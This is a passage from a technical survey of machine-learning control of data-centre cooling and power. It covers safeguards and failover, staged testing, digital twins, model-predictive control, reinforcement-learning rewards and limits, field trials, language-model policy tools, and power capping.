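Even settings that pass every check can make the plant too warm, because a prediction may be wrong. Monitoring software therefore compares the actual readings with the limits. If the optimiser breaks a limit, an automatic failover puts the plant in what DeepMind calls a neutral state, and the site's conventional rules are available as a backup. In Luo and colleagues' buildings, the conventional rules also took over if a bug or conflicting limits left the optimiser with no permitted settings. An operator then had to switch the optimiser back on.

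Monitoring and failover protect the data hall from a bad model or a stalled optimiser, as long as the sensors and the fallback controller still work. In AWS's Tokyo outage, part of the fallback hardware failed along with the control software. The threshold for failover also has to be set carefully. Luo and colleagues allowed small breaches of the limits, and found that the conventional rules sometimes exceeded them too.

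At failover, the optimiser and the conventional rules may have very different setpoints. If the optimiser was running the water at 20 °C and the rules require 16 °C, an abrupt switch could make several chillers and pumps speed up together. DeepMind's smooth transfer is meant to prevent such sudden changes, presumably by moving the setpoints in steps. But a hall that is already overheating needs full cooling at once, so the fallback controller should be able to skip the gradual transfer in an emergency.

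DeepMind also lists constant communication between the cloud and the plant among its safeguards. A common way to monitor such a connection is a heartbeat, a regular signal sent to the local controller, which returns to its own rules if the signal stops. A heartbeat catches network failures and crashed software, but not software that malfunctions while still sending messages. Luo and colleagues' software filled short gaps in the sensor data with earlier readings, so a message could arrive on time but be based on an old temperature.

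Operators can stop the software or override its commands at any time. They may catch problems that nobody thought to write a limit for. Luo and colleagues found that facility managers could easily judge whether a particular situation was acceptable but struggled to list every unacceptable one in advance. Human override works only if someone is watching, the displays are accurate and there is enough time to act.

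These eight safeguards are not fully independent. Several use the same sensors, and most end by handing control to the same conventional rules, so a fault in those sensors or rules could disable more than one safeguard.

### A setpoint that passes in the cloud but not at the plant

Luo and colleagues describe a case in which a local limit helped. At one site, the chilled water could be no warmer than 7.2 °C (45 °F) at a master sensor on the supply pipe. Each chiller used a separate sensor to hold its own setpoint, and one of these read 1.1 °C higher than the master sensor. When that chiller's setpoint was 7.2 °C, the master sensor showed only 6.1 °C, which was colder than necessary. The optimiser learned the difference from the data and chose a setpoint of 8.3 °C, which brought the master reading up to the limit.

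Suppose the operators had also put a local cap of 7.2 °C on the chiller's setpoint. The proposed 8.3 °C would pass the cloud check, because the predicted master reading is 7.2 °C. The local controller would then either refuse the proposal and keep the old setpoint, or clip it to the nearest permitted value, 7.2 °C. Whether clipping helps depends on which sensor is wrong:

| State of the sensors | True water temperature without the cap | True water temperature with the cap |
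|---|---|---|
| Chiller sensor reads 1.1 °C too high | 7.2 °C | 6.1 °C |
| Master sensor reads 1.1 °C too low | 8.3 °C | 7.2 °C |
| Both correct, after a technician recalibrates the chiller sensor | 8.3 °C | 7.2 °C |

In the first case, the cap makes the water colder than necessary, which wastes about 4% of the chiller's power at 3.5% per degree. In the second, the cap is the only automatic safeguard that works, because the cloud prediction and the monitoring both rely on the master sensor, which shows 7.2 °C when the water is at 8.3 °C. In the third, the model's predictions are still based on the old difference between the sensors. The cap would prevent the warm water, while monitoring would detect it only after it occurred.

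Clipping a single setting carries the same risk as accepting only part of a recommendation, because the other settings may depend on it. It is safer to reject the whole combination and keep the previous settings until the software finds another combination.

### Testing before the software takes control

*LC-Opt* (Naug, Guillen and colleagues, 2025) presents a simulation for comparing controllers, based on the liquid cooling of the Frontier supercomputer. The paper proposes testing a learned controller in four phases. The team has run first-phase tests and describes the other three phases as planned.

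The first phase takes place entirely in simulation. Engineers train the controller, look for failures and write rules to stop it from breaking temperature or power limits. In the team's own tests, some learned controllers were much better than conventional rules and others were much worse:

| Controller | Time servers spent at 20–40 °C | Average cooling-tower power |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional rules | 77% | 237 kW |
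| Best learned controller | 96% | 207 kW |
| Learned control of the towers only, using another training method | 45% | 208 kW |

The two learned controllers in the table used almost the same tower power, so a test that measured only energy would not have shown the difference between them.

One of the paper's examples shows why the extra rules are needed. A learned controller set the coolant to 40.95 °C when two of the three groups of servers were already above 40 °C, the top of the study's ideal range. The study's conventional controller never sets the coolant above 30 °C, so a rule with that limit would have lowered the setting by about 11 °C. A language model's explanation of the choice described the temperatures as tolerable. A human expert criticised other parts of the explanation but accepted that description, which suggests that a plausible explanation can make a doubtful setting harder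 to spot.

Engineers can also test the prediction model directly. Luo and colleagues found that the predictions of their early models often didn't depend on the settings at all. The conventional rules had rarely varied some settings, so a model could predict the historical data well without learning what those settings did. The team wrote a few dozen checks based on engineering knowledge, such as whether the predicted energy use changed correctly when one of two chillers was turned off. They relied mainly on the combined score from these checks to decide whether to deploy a new model.

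In the second phase, hardware-in-the-loop testing, the controller runs a small physical cooling system. This can expose problems the simulation left out, such as slow valves or noisy sensors. But a small test rig can't reproduce everything that happens in a full-sized plant.

The third phase is shadow operation. The controller receives live data from a real data centre and calculates settings, but only logs them while the existing system stays in charge. Staff can see how the controller handles missing data and whether it proposes anything absurd, but not how the plant would have responded. For example, if the controller keeps proposing water at 24 °C while the existing system holds it at 20 °C, the log provides no evidence of how the hall would behave with water at 24 °C.

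In the fourth phase, the controller runs a small, non-critical part of the plant under supervision before engineers extend its control. Luo and colleagues' software saved the least energy when the weather was hot and the load was high, probably because the equipment was already close to its maximum, which left the software few options. A successful trial in mild weather would therefore be weak evidence of how the controller would perform on the hottest day of the year.

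Frequent retraining makes staged testing harder. Luo and colleagues retrained their model every day, so the model in control soon differed from the one they had first tested. Nobody could repeat all four phases of testing daily. An operator can either freeze the model, which stops it from adapting as the equipment ages, or automate the offline checks and rely on the live safeguards to catch problems those checks miss.

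### Testing every action in a digital twin

Another approach is to simulate each action just before the plant receives it. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a design, developed at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore and the Chinese technology company Alibaba. The design uses a digital twin that the software keeps adjusting to match live sensor data.

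Engineers first train several controllers in the twin. Once the system is running, each controller proposes an action and the twin simulates the result. If an action would break a limit, the software replaces it with the closest safe one:

safe action = the permitted action a′ with the smallest distance from the proposed action a

The software then picks the best of the resulting actions. Before the action goes to the plant, an expert can approve it, change it or choose a more cautious alternative.

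This kind of check can catch problems that fixed limits miss. A water temperature of 20 °C and a low fan speed may each be within its permitted range but together provide too little cooling. A local controller that checks each setting separately would accept both, while an accurate twin would predict the overheating.

Zhang and colleagues modelled a real data centre and compared two learned strategies with conventional rules. One controlled only the air handlers and used 3.08% less cooling energy than the rules. The other also chose the chilled-water temperature and used 4.09% less. Throughout the test, both kept the air entering the servers between 18 and 27 °C and its humidity between 30% and 60%.

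Much of the saving came from running the air-handler fans more slowly. The second strategy also made the chilled water colder, so the chillers used more power, but the plant pumped less water and total energy use fell.

The comparison took place in the digital twin, although the paper's abstract describes case studies on a "real-world data center cooling system". The researchers adjusted the twin to match the plant's records, and its average error ranged from 0.5% for the temperature of the returning chilled water to 2.9% for pump power. The average error for the whole cooling plant's power was 1.86%, almost half of the larger saving. The saving could still be real, because many of the errors would cancel out when comparing two strategies in the same model.

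The evidence on safety is weaker. The published errors don't cover the temperature or humidity of the air entering the servers, the two conditions the test had to keep within limits. The only air temperature they cover is the average for air returning to the air handlers, which can miss the hot spots that slower fans make more likely.

The perfect record on temperature and humidity is also partly a result of the method. Zhang and colleagues trained the controllers in the twin, rejected the ones that broke limits there, and tested the rest in the same twin. If the twin underestimates how much a hall warms at low fan speeds, a controller can learn to run the fans too slowly, and tests in the same twin won't reveal the error. A second model, built separately from different data, would be a stronger check. A simple local limit on fan speed would be too, because it doesn't depend on the twin.

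The theoretical guarantees similarly depend on how closely the digital twin matches the plant. Zhang and colleagues show that the gap between simulated and real performance disappears as the twin becomes an exact copy. Updating the twin with live data should reduce the gap, but those data come mainly from settings the plant has already used. The twin is therefore likely to be least accurate for the unfamiliar settings that most need checking.

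Expert review could catch some of these errors. But reviewing every action would return the system to advisory mode, with the same demands on staff that led Google to automate its own system. Experts could instead review only unusual proposals, such as those the software had to alter or those outside the range of past operation.

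## Control methods: model-predictive control and reinforcement learning

An optimiser that rarely proposes unsafe settings depends less on the checks around it. Most research on direct control uses model-predictive control (MPC), which plans a few steps ahead with a model of the plant, or reinforcement learning (RL), which learns from past or simulated results which actions work best. The two overlap, because many RL systems also learn a model and use it to search for good actions.

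### How model-predictive control plans ahead

An MPC controller predicts how a sequence of settings would affect the plant over a short period, called the horizon. A typical version solves this problem:

minimise E₁ + E₂ + … + E_H, subject to T_k ≤ T_max and |u_k − u_(k−1)| ≤ Δ at every step k

H is the number of steps in the horizon. For each step k, E_k is the predicted energy use, T_k the predicted temperature and u_k the setting. Δ is the largest change the equipment can make in one step. The controller applies only the first setting, takes new readings and solves the problem again. Frequent replanning limits the harm from an imperfect model, because each plan starts from measured temperatures.

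The horizon has to be long enough for the equipment to respond. Suppose a hall is at 26 °C with a limit of 27 °C, and its fans are running at 50% but need to run at 70% to hold the temperature steady. The hall warms by 0.05 °C a minute for each percentage point below 70%, and the fans can speed up by only 10 points a minute. A controller with a one-minute horizon would leave the fans at 50%, because the hall would reach 27 °C but not exceed it. Over the next minute, the hall would warm to 27.5 °C even with the largest permitted increase in fan speed. A controller with a two-minute horizon would raise the fans to 60% at once, so the hall would reach only 26.5 °C after the first minute, leaving time for another increase.

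MPC also depends on a reasonably good model. Jadhav and Liu cite a 2014 result in which ordinary rules outperformed MPC once the model's uncertainty passed about 67%.

### A trial on a live server floor at Google

Lazic and colleagues used MPC to run the dozens of air handlers on one server floor of a large data centre. Each unit had a fan and a chilled-water valve. Under the existing system, each also had its own PID controller, which used nearby pressure sensors and the temperature of the air leaving that unit. Because the controllers worked independently, some units could be almost idle while others ran at full capacity, and another layer of software had to rebalance them.

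The new controller started with a model that predicted no change whatever the fans and valves did. For three hours it moved every fan and valve at random to learn their effects. Every 30 seconds, each setting took a small random step up or down:

next setting = current setting + random step, kept within a safe range

The team took the safe ranges from past records and capped the size of each step, since large changes can wear out the equipment. This made the exploration safe without relying on the untrained model, but it assumed that settings that were safe individually would also be safe together. If every fan had drifted to its minimum at once, the floor might have received too little air, though this was unlikely with dozens of independent random movements.

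From these data the controller learned a linear model:

x[t] = A₁x[t−1] + … + A₅x[t−5] + B₁u[t−1] + … + B₅u[t−5] + C d[t−1]

Here x stands for the temperatures and air pressures, u for the fan speeds and valve openings, and d for conditions the controller cannot change, namely server power and the temperature of the incoming water. The matrices A, B and C contain the learned weights. The model used five 30-second steps of history, or two and a half minutes. Three hours of data were enough largely because the team let each reading depend only on nearby equipment and used the same weights wherever the layout repeated. Setting up the cooling controls on a new floor normally takes weeks.

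The random movements mattered more than the amount of data. Lazic and colleagues trained two other models for comparison and let each of the three run the floor for about a day:

| Training data | Control cost (index, lower is better) |
|---|---|
| 3 hours of random exploration | 110 |
| A week of records from the PID controllers | 118 |
| 3 hours in which the controller always applied the settings that looked best so far | 140 |

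The week of records contained 56 times as much data as the three hours, but the PID controllers had held conditions so steady that the records showed little about the effect of each fan and valve.

The controller's objective treated temperature as a target:

minimise the sum of q × (reading − target)² + r × (setting − minimum setting)²

The weights q and r set the balance between holding the targets and saving fan power and water. Only the fans and valves had hard limits, so the controller could let the temperature drift above its target if that saved enough fan power or water. It solved this problem every 30 seconds, with about 1,200 variables. On a floor with 60 air handlers, that would mean a plan of ten steps, or five minutes. Each plan treated server power and water temperature as constant, so the controller could respond to a jump in load only after it happened.

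To measure the saving, the team compared a day of MPC with a week of PID control. The cost index was 117 for MPC and 142 for PID. Jadhav and Liu describe this as a cost reduction of 17.9%, but the index is calculated from the squared terms in the objective and doesn't measure money spent. The monetary cost of MPC was 6% lower than that of PID when MPC controlled the same temperature as the old system, and 9.3% lower when it controlled the cold aisles directly. Lazic and colleagues attributed part of the potential saving to running at slightly higher values, which reduces the thermal margin. The PID controllers had the lower cost index when the load was light and the water was cold.

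The test lasted only one day, and the comparison excluded about a quarter of the data because those readings were too far from their targets. Any overheating would have been in that quarter. Lazic and colleagues showed that conditions usually stayed near the targets, but did not count how often the temperature exceeded a limit.

### States, actions and rewards

Reinforcement learning (RL) describes control in terms of a state, an action and a reward. In the system that Luo and colleagues tested in two commercial buildings, the state was a set of 50 sensor readings, the action was a choice of twelve settings, and the reward was the energy used in the next five minutes with a minus sign in front. A rule for choosing an action in each state is called a policy. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward:

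maximise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the first step, r₁ for the next, and so on. The discount factor γ is usually slightly below 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With five-minute steps and a γ of 0.9, overheating an hour from now would count 28% as much as overheating now. Luo and colleagues used a fixed 15-minute horizon instead of discounting, partly because building managers found it easier to understand.

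A policy can perform badly on anything its reward leaves out. In LC-Opt, the simulation of liquid cooling by Naug and colleagues, the reward for controlling the cooling towers is the negative of the towers' power use, with no temperature term. A separate reward, for the controller that sets coolant temperature, flow and valves, penalises hot servers. The missing temperature term probably helps explain why one controller that ran only the towers used little power but kept the servers in their ideal range just 45% of the time.

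### Penalties and hard limits

Designers often handle overheating by subtracting a penalty from the reward. Suppose the limit at the server inlets is 27 °C and the reward for each five-minute period is:

reward = −(cooling power in kW) − w × (degrees above 27 °C)

| Setting | Cooling power | Inlet temperature | Reward if w = 10 | Reward if w = 30 | Under a hard limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster fans | 100 kW | 26 °C | −100 | −100 | Allowed |
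| Slower fans | 80 kW | 28 °C | −90 | −110 | Rejected |

With a weight of 10, the slower fans score higher because the 20 kW saving outweighs the penalty for one degree of overheating. A weight of 30 reverses that result but can still favour overheating in other cases. For example, a policy that saves 10 kW in all twelve periods of an hour and overheats the hall by 3 °C in one of them gains 120 points and loses 90, so it still scores higher than the safe policy. Rare events affect the score even less. A one-in-a-thousand chance of overheating by 10 °C lowers the expected score by only 0.3 points, about the same as using an extra 0.3 kW of cooling power in one period.

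A hard temperature limit rules out unsafe settings however much energy they would save. But if the limit applies to a predicted temperature, it is only as reliable as the prediction. With a limit of 27 °C, for example, the controller would accept a setting that actually produces 28 °C if the model predicted 26.9 °C. After a chiller failure, there may be no setting that satisfies the limit, so the controller needs a rule for that case.

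Luo and colleagues filtered out settings that their model predicted would break a limit, partly because they found it very hard to get managers to put a number on the penalty for each breach.

Another approach, Lagrangian relaxation, adjusts the weight w during training, raising it when violations exceed an agreed average and lowering it when they fall below. According to *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems*, RL software trained this way took control of heating and cooling in a 15,000 m² commercial building in northern Europe in 2020. A limit on the average can still allow a short, severe breach, which is a bigger problem in a data hall than in an office.

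Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, used a penalty that starts before the temperature T reaches its threshold ρ:

penalty = β × ln(1 + e^(T − ρ))

With β set to 1, the penalty is 0.05 at 3 °C below the threshold, 0.69 at the threshold and 3.05 at 3 °C above it. This encourages the policy to keep some margin, but a large enough saving in fan power could still outweigh the penalty.

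### Field trials

Besides Google's work, the main published trials are those by Luo and colleagues, Zhan and colleagues, and Meta, which describes its pilot in *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024).

| Trial | What the software controlled | Duration | Baseline | Reported saving | Temperature record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lazic and colleagues | Air-handler fans and valves on one server floor | About a day for each version | A week of PID control | 6–9% of the running cost of the air handlers | Close to targets; no count of violations |
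| Luo and colleagues | Chiller plants at two commercial sites | 3 months at each | Tuned conventional rules, on alternate days | 9% and 13% of plant energy | Violations about as common as under the rules |
| Zhan and colleagues | Air-handler fans and valves in two server rooms | More than 2,000 hours in total | PID control, on other dates | 14–21% of air-handler energy, relative to server energy | No violations |
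| Meta | Supply airflow in one data-centre region | Since 2021 | The setpoints of the original management system | 20% of supply-fan energy and 4% of water | Always within specification |

The trials by Luo and colleagues have the best design, because the software and the rules alternated at the same site in the same season. Trane, the equipment maker that supplied the rules, had tuned them beforehand, so the baseline was stronger than it would be in most buildings. But neither site was a data centre. One plant cooled several university buildings, where the saving was 9%, and the other cooled a complex of shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic, where it was 13%.

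These buildings were in one way harder to control than a data centre, because their cooling demand changed more often than it usually does at Google's sites, but mistakes had smaller consequences. Some violations occurred because the team had set the limits too tightly. Matching the violation rate of the rule-based controls is acceptable in a shopping centre, but it doesn't show that the software could keep a data hall within its limits.

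Like Lazic and colleagues, the team found that records from conventional control were poor training data. They had about ten times as much data from the conventional rules as from the RL software, but the model learned the effect of the condenser-water pumps only after they trained it on the software's own data. They also left the number of running chillers to hand-written rules. A chiller could switch on or off at most once every two hours, so a model that predicted 15 minutes ahead could not show whether the remaining chillers would be enough.

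Zhan and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence from a working data centre. Their software ran in two server rooms at a commercial site in China during 2024. The operator let it control four of the air handlers at first, then six, and eventually all ten or eleven in a room. The team measured the air handlers' energy as a percentage of the servers' energy:

| Period | Control | Room A | Room B |
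|---|---|---|---|
| 5–6 May | PID | 4.3–4.4% | 6.0% |
| 7–9 May | RL, 4 or 6 air handlers | 3.6–3.7% | 5.2% |
| 23–29 September | RL, all air handlers | 3.6% | 5.1% |
| 30 October–12 November | RL, all air handlers | 3.4% | 4.9% |

The highest savings, 20% and 21%, come from comparing the autumn runs with PID control in May. Controlling more air handlers probably helped, but the chilled water may also have been colder in autumn, which would have reduced the airflow the rooms needed. The comparisons within one week in May are more reliable and give savings of 14–18%. In a longer test, the RL software controlled four air handlers in Room B for two weeks in June, and the PID controllers ran them for two weeks in July. The RL software used less energy at every level of server load.

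The measured saving covers only the air handlers, although the paper's abstract describes it as a saving in "the DC cooling system". The software tended to slow the fans and open the water valves slightly further, which could have increased the load on the pumps and chillers elsewhere in the building. Even if it did not, the saving equalled only about 0.7–1.2% of the servers' energy use.

The cold aisles stayed below their 25 °C threshold, and in a 48-hour comparison they were slightly cooler than under PID control, so the software saved energy in that test without reducing the thermal margin. But 2,000 hours is less than three months. If violations occurred independently at a constant rate, 2,000 hours without one would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with up to about 13 a year. For part of that time, PID controllers also ran most of the air handlers in the room and could have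 compensated for a mistake by the software.

Meta's pilot has run longer, but the company has published less about it. Its data centres blow outside air through the halls and cool it with a water mist when necessary. The software sets the airflow, while the management system still controls temperature and humidity. The fan saving requires only a small reduction in airflow because, by the cube rule, 7% less air cuts fan power by 20%.

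Meta wrote that conditions stayed within specification, which allowed temperatures of about 18 to 30 °C. It showed one week of setpoints as an illustration and did not describe a controlled comparison. The company may have calculated the saving from the difference between the new and old airflow setpoints. That would be reasonable for fan energy, but it would not show how the hall would have behaved under the old setpoints. In 2024 Meta was extending the software to its other existing data centres, which suggests that its engineers trusted the results.

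*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* reports that the Canadian telecoms company TELUS and the Vector Institute, a research centre, have launched an RL system for cooling network sites. The review gives no figures for the system's savings or violations.

### Results from simulation

Many more RL controllers have run only in simulation. *Reinforcement Learning Testbed for Power-Consumption Optimization* (2018) reported that a learned controller beat the simulator's built-in one by 22%, and described plans to test it in an IBM data centre. Zhang and colleagues list simulated savings of up to 15% for one method and 3–5.5% for another. Ullah and colleagues cite a review which found that fewer than a quarter of studies of RL for building climate control had tested it in a real building.

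A method that keeps temperatures within limits in simulation may not do so on real hardware. Yuanlong Li, Yonggang Wen and colleagues' 2019 method, with savings of up to 15%, stayed within limits in simulation. When Zhan and colleagues later tried it on a small physical testbed with 22 servers and one air handler, the cold aisle exceeded their 22 °C threshold. That threshold was strict and the equipment was different, so this was a harder test and not a direct repeat.

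Zhan and colleagues argue that simulators differ too much from real plants for policies trained in them to be of much use. Meta's pilot is a counterexample, although its software controls one setpoint, while Zhan and colleagues' software controls up to 22 fans and valves. Meta (2022) chose simulation because a single miscalculation in a live data centre could cause a loss of power. Its simulator calculates heat and airflow from physical equations and the building's design, so the software can be trained on weather and loads that the site has never had. Meta starts each simulation from a real past state, tries many airflow settings and trains the policy to copy the best ones.

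Simulated training can also fail because RL algorithms can settle on a poor policy with no sign that anything is wrong (Rawat, 2026, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*).

### Safety methods inside the algorithm

Designers can reduce the risk of a dangerous policy during training instead of relying entirely on outside checks. In offline RL, the algorithm learns only from logged data, so it never has to try random settings on a live plant. Its weakness is that it may overestimate the value of actions that the logs don't contain, because no experience corrects the mistake. Zhan and colleagues countered this by rewarding the policy for staying close to what the old controllers had done:

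maximise λ × Q − (proposed action − logged action)² − physics penalty

Q is the policy's estimate of future reward, and λ sets how far the policy may depart from the logged actions to get a higher Q. On the testbed, this method had no violations in six-hour runs at three levels of load. Another offline method, CQL, exceeded the temperature threshold. Learning from logs therefore makes training safe, but it does not guarantee that the resulting policy is safe. It also assumes that the plant still behaves as it did when the logs were made, which may not be true after operators repair a chiller or install denser racks.

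Training can also begin by having the policy copy the existing rule-based controller. The policy is then trained to improve on it, so its early mistakes are likely to be small. Ullah and colleagues describe a method that combines this with a model that corrects unsafe actions, much as DCVerse does. They report that it reduced temperature violations "by a wide margin" compared with adding a penalty to the reward, but give no figure. The protection depends on the old rules being safe and on the correcting model being accurate for the action in question.

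Some designers build known physics into the model with monotonicity constraints, which fix the direction of an effect, as Jadhav and Liu did in their January 2026 study. Such a constraint could ensure that a model never predicts a cooler hall when server power rises and nothing else changes. This rules out absurd predictions where data is scarce, but it does not make the size of the predicted effect correct. Designers also have to choose the direction carefully. A rule that faster fans always lower every temperature would be wrong, because more air from an air handler usually cools the servers but also leaves the coil slightly warmer if the water valve stays in the same position.

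Zhan and colleagues used a different physical constraint, based on the idea that the laws of motion work equally well forwards and backwards in time. Heat does not flow backwards in practice, but the constraint requires only that a model predicting the next state and a model working back from it agree about the change between them. The constraint reduced prediction errors and increased the controller's energy savings on the testbed. These results concern accuracy and efficiency, so they are only indirect evidence about safety.

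Lyapunov methods aim to stop a plant from drifting further into danger. The designer chooses a function V that is zero in the safe region and grows outside it, and then permits only actions that satisfy:

V(next state) ≤ V(current state)

If V is the square of the number of degrees above 25 °C, a hall at 28 °C has a V of 9. An action that would cool it to 27.5 °C lowers V to 6.25 and passes, while one that would let it reach 28.5 °C raises V to 12.25 and fails. As long as the rule holds at every step, the hall can never get hotter than it was when it left the safe region. But the software has to predict the next state correctly, and some available action has to satisfy the rule, which none would after a complete loss of cooling. A single V for the whole room could also miss a hot rack. Ullah and colleagues describe a version that measures compliance rack by rack, but they give no violation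 figures for it.

Uncertainty-aware planning leaves more margin where the model's predictions are less certain. Luo and colleagues used a margin of one standard deviation of their networks' predictions. If the actual errors followed a bell curve with that standard deviation, a setting at the edge of what this margin allows would still break the limit about 16% of the time. Two standard deviations would reduce this to about 2%, but would also rule out some of the more efficient settings. The choice matters because an optimiser often finds its largest savings at the edge of the permitted range.

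The software normally marked down settings whose energy use was hard to predict, but favoured them when exploring. It applied the cautious temperature rule even then, so it did not deliberately take risks with temperature. Zhang and colleagues describe a related form of MPC that runs each plan through many randomly sampled versions of the model. Neither approach helps if all the models make the same mistake or leave out the same failure, such as a stopped pump.

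### Language models that write or adapt control policies

A learned policy can become outdated when an operator adds servers or promises a customer a different temperature range, and retraining it takes time. In *DCoPilot*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose using a large language model to speed this up. The operator describes a goal in ordinary language, such as minimising cooling power while keeping a hall within a set temperature range, and the model turns it into code for several possible reward functions.

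The software tests each reward by training RL policies in simulation at the highest and lowest server loads and temperature limits. It reports the results to the language model, which writes improved rewards. Once the software has selected a reward, it trains policies for a range of loads and limits and records their behaviour. A second neural network, called a hypernetwork, then learns to produce the weights of a suitable policy from the load and the limit alone. When either changes, the hypernetwork immediately supplies a new policy, and this policy, not the language model, controls the cooling.

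Li and colleagues compared DCoPilot with other uses of language models on five simulated tasks:

| Method | Average temperature violation, range across tasks |
|---|---|
| DCoPilot | 0.01–0.19 °C |
| Language model writes code for a PID controller | 0.05–0.36 °C |
| Language model writes a reward for a single fixed policy | 0.99–8.78 °C |
| Language model chooses every setting | 3.13–5.90 °C |

DCoPilot did best, but its lead over the much simpler PID code was small. The paper's text gives the other methods' violations as 0.77 to 8.78 °C, a range that omits the PID results in the paper's table. DCoPilot was clearly more efficient than the PID code in one of the three tasks confined to a server room, with a PUE of 1.63 against 1.75. In the other two, the PUE difference was at most 0.01.

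The language model in these tests was GPT-3.5-Turbo, which OpenAI released in 2023, so the poor results from letting it choose every setting may not apply to current models. GPT-3.5-Turbo held the temperature well when only the limit changed, but when the number of servers changed, its average error was 7.24 °C, and it broke the limit every time in rooms with 140 servers or more. It had relied on examples from past operation, none of which resembled the fuller rooms.

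In a simulated 40-day run with two changes of conditions, DCoPilot's temperature violations stayed below 0.1 °C, while the fixed policy's reached 4 °C. The fixed policy remained in control during the ten days of retraining after each change. A careful operator would return to conventional rules during that time, so the comparison exaggerates the practical benefit. DCoPilot can adapt only to loads and limits within the range it trained on. A new type of cooling equipment would require new simulations and more training.

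Li and colleagues cite an October 2023 failure at an Equinix data centre in Singapore to support the case for fast adaptation. During a planned upgrade, someone misconfigured the chilled-water system, and the resulting overheating disrupted banking services. The failure shows how much damage a wrong setting can do, but generating policies faster would not necessarily have prevented a manual error in configuring the plant.

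LC-Opt gives language models a more direct role. Naug and colleagues train an RL policy in their simulation of the Frontier supercomputer's cooling, then fine-tune a language model on records of the policy's decisions so that the model learns to choose similar settings and explain them. The fine-tuned model can inherit the RL policy's mistakes and add its own. Other language-model agents monitor the sensors, look for failing equipment, manage the configuration and answer operators' questions. Naug and colleagues also copied RL policies into decision trees, whose rules an engineer can read directly and verify more easily than a written explanation.

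DCoPilot's published results come from simulated air-cooled data centres, and LC-Opt's come from the digital twin of Frontier, so neither system controlled real cooling equipment in those tests.

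## Managing electrical load with forecasts and power caps

Operators can also keep a hall cool by limiting the heat servers produce. Load-management software does this by controlling how much electricity the servers draw, though the software's main purpose is to fit more servers onto a fixed power supply without tripping a circuit breaker.

### Why operators connect more servers than they can fully power

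Power oversubscription means installing servers whose combined maximum draw exceeds what the supply can deliver. Operators do this because servers rarely all reach their maximum at once, and unused supply is expensive. *Dynamo* (Wu, Deng et al., 2016), which describes Facebook's load-management system, puts the cost of power capacity at $10–20 million per megawatt and reports that new capacity can take several years to build.

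In Facebook's design, a main switchboard rated at 2.5 MW feeds up to four smaller switchboards rated at 1.25 MW each. Four of these could together carry 5 MW, twice what the main one can supply. The smaller switchboards feed 190 kW panels at the ends of the server rows. A breaker at each level cuts the power if the load stays too high for too long.

Combining the power draw of many servers smooths out their individual peaks. Wu and colleagues tracked about 30,000 servers for six months. In 99% of one-minute periods, power varied by less than 32% at a rack but by less than 3.3% at a main switchboard.

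Suppose a row has a limit of 200 kW and holds AI servers that typically draw 7 kW each and 10 kW at their peak. Without oversubscription, the operator could install 20 servers. With 25, the row could be in any of these states:

| Servers at their peak | Row power | Power to shed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 175 kW | none |
| 8 | 199 kW | none |
| 15 | 220 kW | 20 kW |
| 25 | 250 kW | 50 kW |

If each server peaks 10% of the time, independently of the others, nine or more of the 25 will peak together for only about four hours a year. If they all work on one job and peak together, the row will exceed its limit 10% of the time. Training a large AI model is closer to the second case, because thousands of GPUs, the processors that do most AI work, compute in step. *Lit Silicon* (2025) notes that training uses nearly all the power set aside for it. Inference, or running a trained model to answer requests,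 leaves more room for oversubscription.

The operator also needs enough work that can be slowed. Suppose power capping, which forces servers to draw less power, can cut a server's draw from 10 kW to 5 kW. If 10 of the 25 servers run urgent work and can't be capped, capping the other 15 reduces the row's draw to 175 kW. If 18 run urgent work, the row can't go below 215 kW, and capping can't protect the breaker.

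### A control loop that works in seconds

Load-management software measures power, may predict how it will change, chooses which work to slow or move, applies power caps, and releases them when demand falls. How quickly it must act depends on how long the circuit breakers can carry an overload before they trip. Wu and colleagues found that a row panel could run at 10% over its rating for about 17 minutes, but at 40% over for only about a minute. A main switchboard could trip after two minutes at 5% over its rating.

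Dynamo used fixed rules. Every three seconds, it added up the power readings from the servers on each row panel. When the total passed a threshold, typically 99% of the breaker's limit, Dynamo capped the servers' power to bring the total down to 5% below the limit. It lifted the caps only after power fell below a third, lower threshold, to avoid repeatedly switching them on and off. In the example row with all 25 servers at their peak, this rule would cut power by 60 kW.

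Dynamo capped the least important services first and, among those, the servers drawing the most power. Higher in the power distribution system, it took cuts from branches that exceeded their planned share. Wu and colleagues give the example of a 300 kW device with two branches, each planned for 150 kW. If one draws 190 kW and the other 130 kW, Dynamo takes the whole 20 kW cut from the 190 kW branch.

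During a load test in Virginia, Dynamo brought the power draw of a row of web servers back to a safe level in about six seconds. In Iowa, servers restarting after an outage pushed the load on one switchboard to 1.3 times its normal daily peak, and Dynamo capped the power of three rows to keep the switchboard below its limit. Wu and colleagues credited Dynamo with preventing 18 potential outages in six months. Some of those overloads might have ended before a breaker tripped, so the true number could be lower. Dynamo also let Facebook fit 8% more servers into one existing data centre.

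Google's Thunderbolt system slows batch work, such as log processing, but leaves alone tasks on the same server that answer users' requests (Li, Wang and colleagues, *Thunderbolt*, 2020). It reads power meters near the breakers once a second. When power reaches 98% of the limit, it cuts each batch task to about 1% of its previous processor time. This lowers power quickly but wastes capacity, so Thunderbolt then uses a gentler rule at 96%, which cuts processor time by a quarter each second until power falls below that level.

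Google allowed five seconds for a response and chose 98% because power in a nearly full cluster had never risen by more than 2% of the limit in that time. Thunderbolt releases the machines at random moments over a period of up to 20 seconds, since releasing them all at once could cause another surge.

Google deliberately triggered Thunderbolt in working clusters of tens of thousands of machines. Power fell substantially in about two seconds. The slowest 1% of storage reads took at least 78–80 ms during capping, compared with 79 ms normally, so capping had little effect on the protected services. Thunderbolt allowed Google to oversubscribe power by 9–25% in clusters where it could not do so before.

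Neither system needs a forecast to apply an ordinary cap, but forecasts can make caps less frequent. *SmoothOperator* (2018) describes how Facebook used records of past demand to put services with different peak times on the same power device, which lowered the device's peak. Microsoft used machine learning to identify which Azure virtual machines could tolerate being slowed by a cap. This raised Azure's safe oversubscription from about 6% to about 12%, according to *A Theory of Probabilistic Power Provisioning for Data Centers* (2026).

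### Power limits in AI clusters

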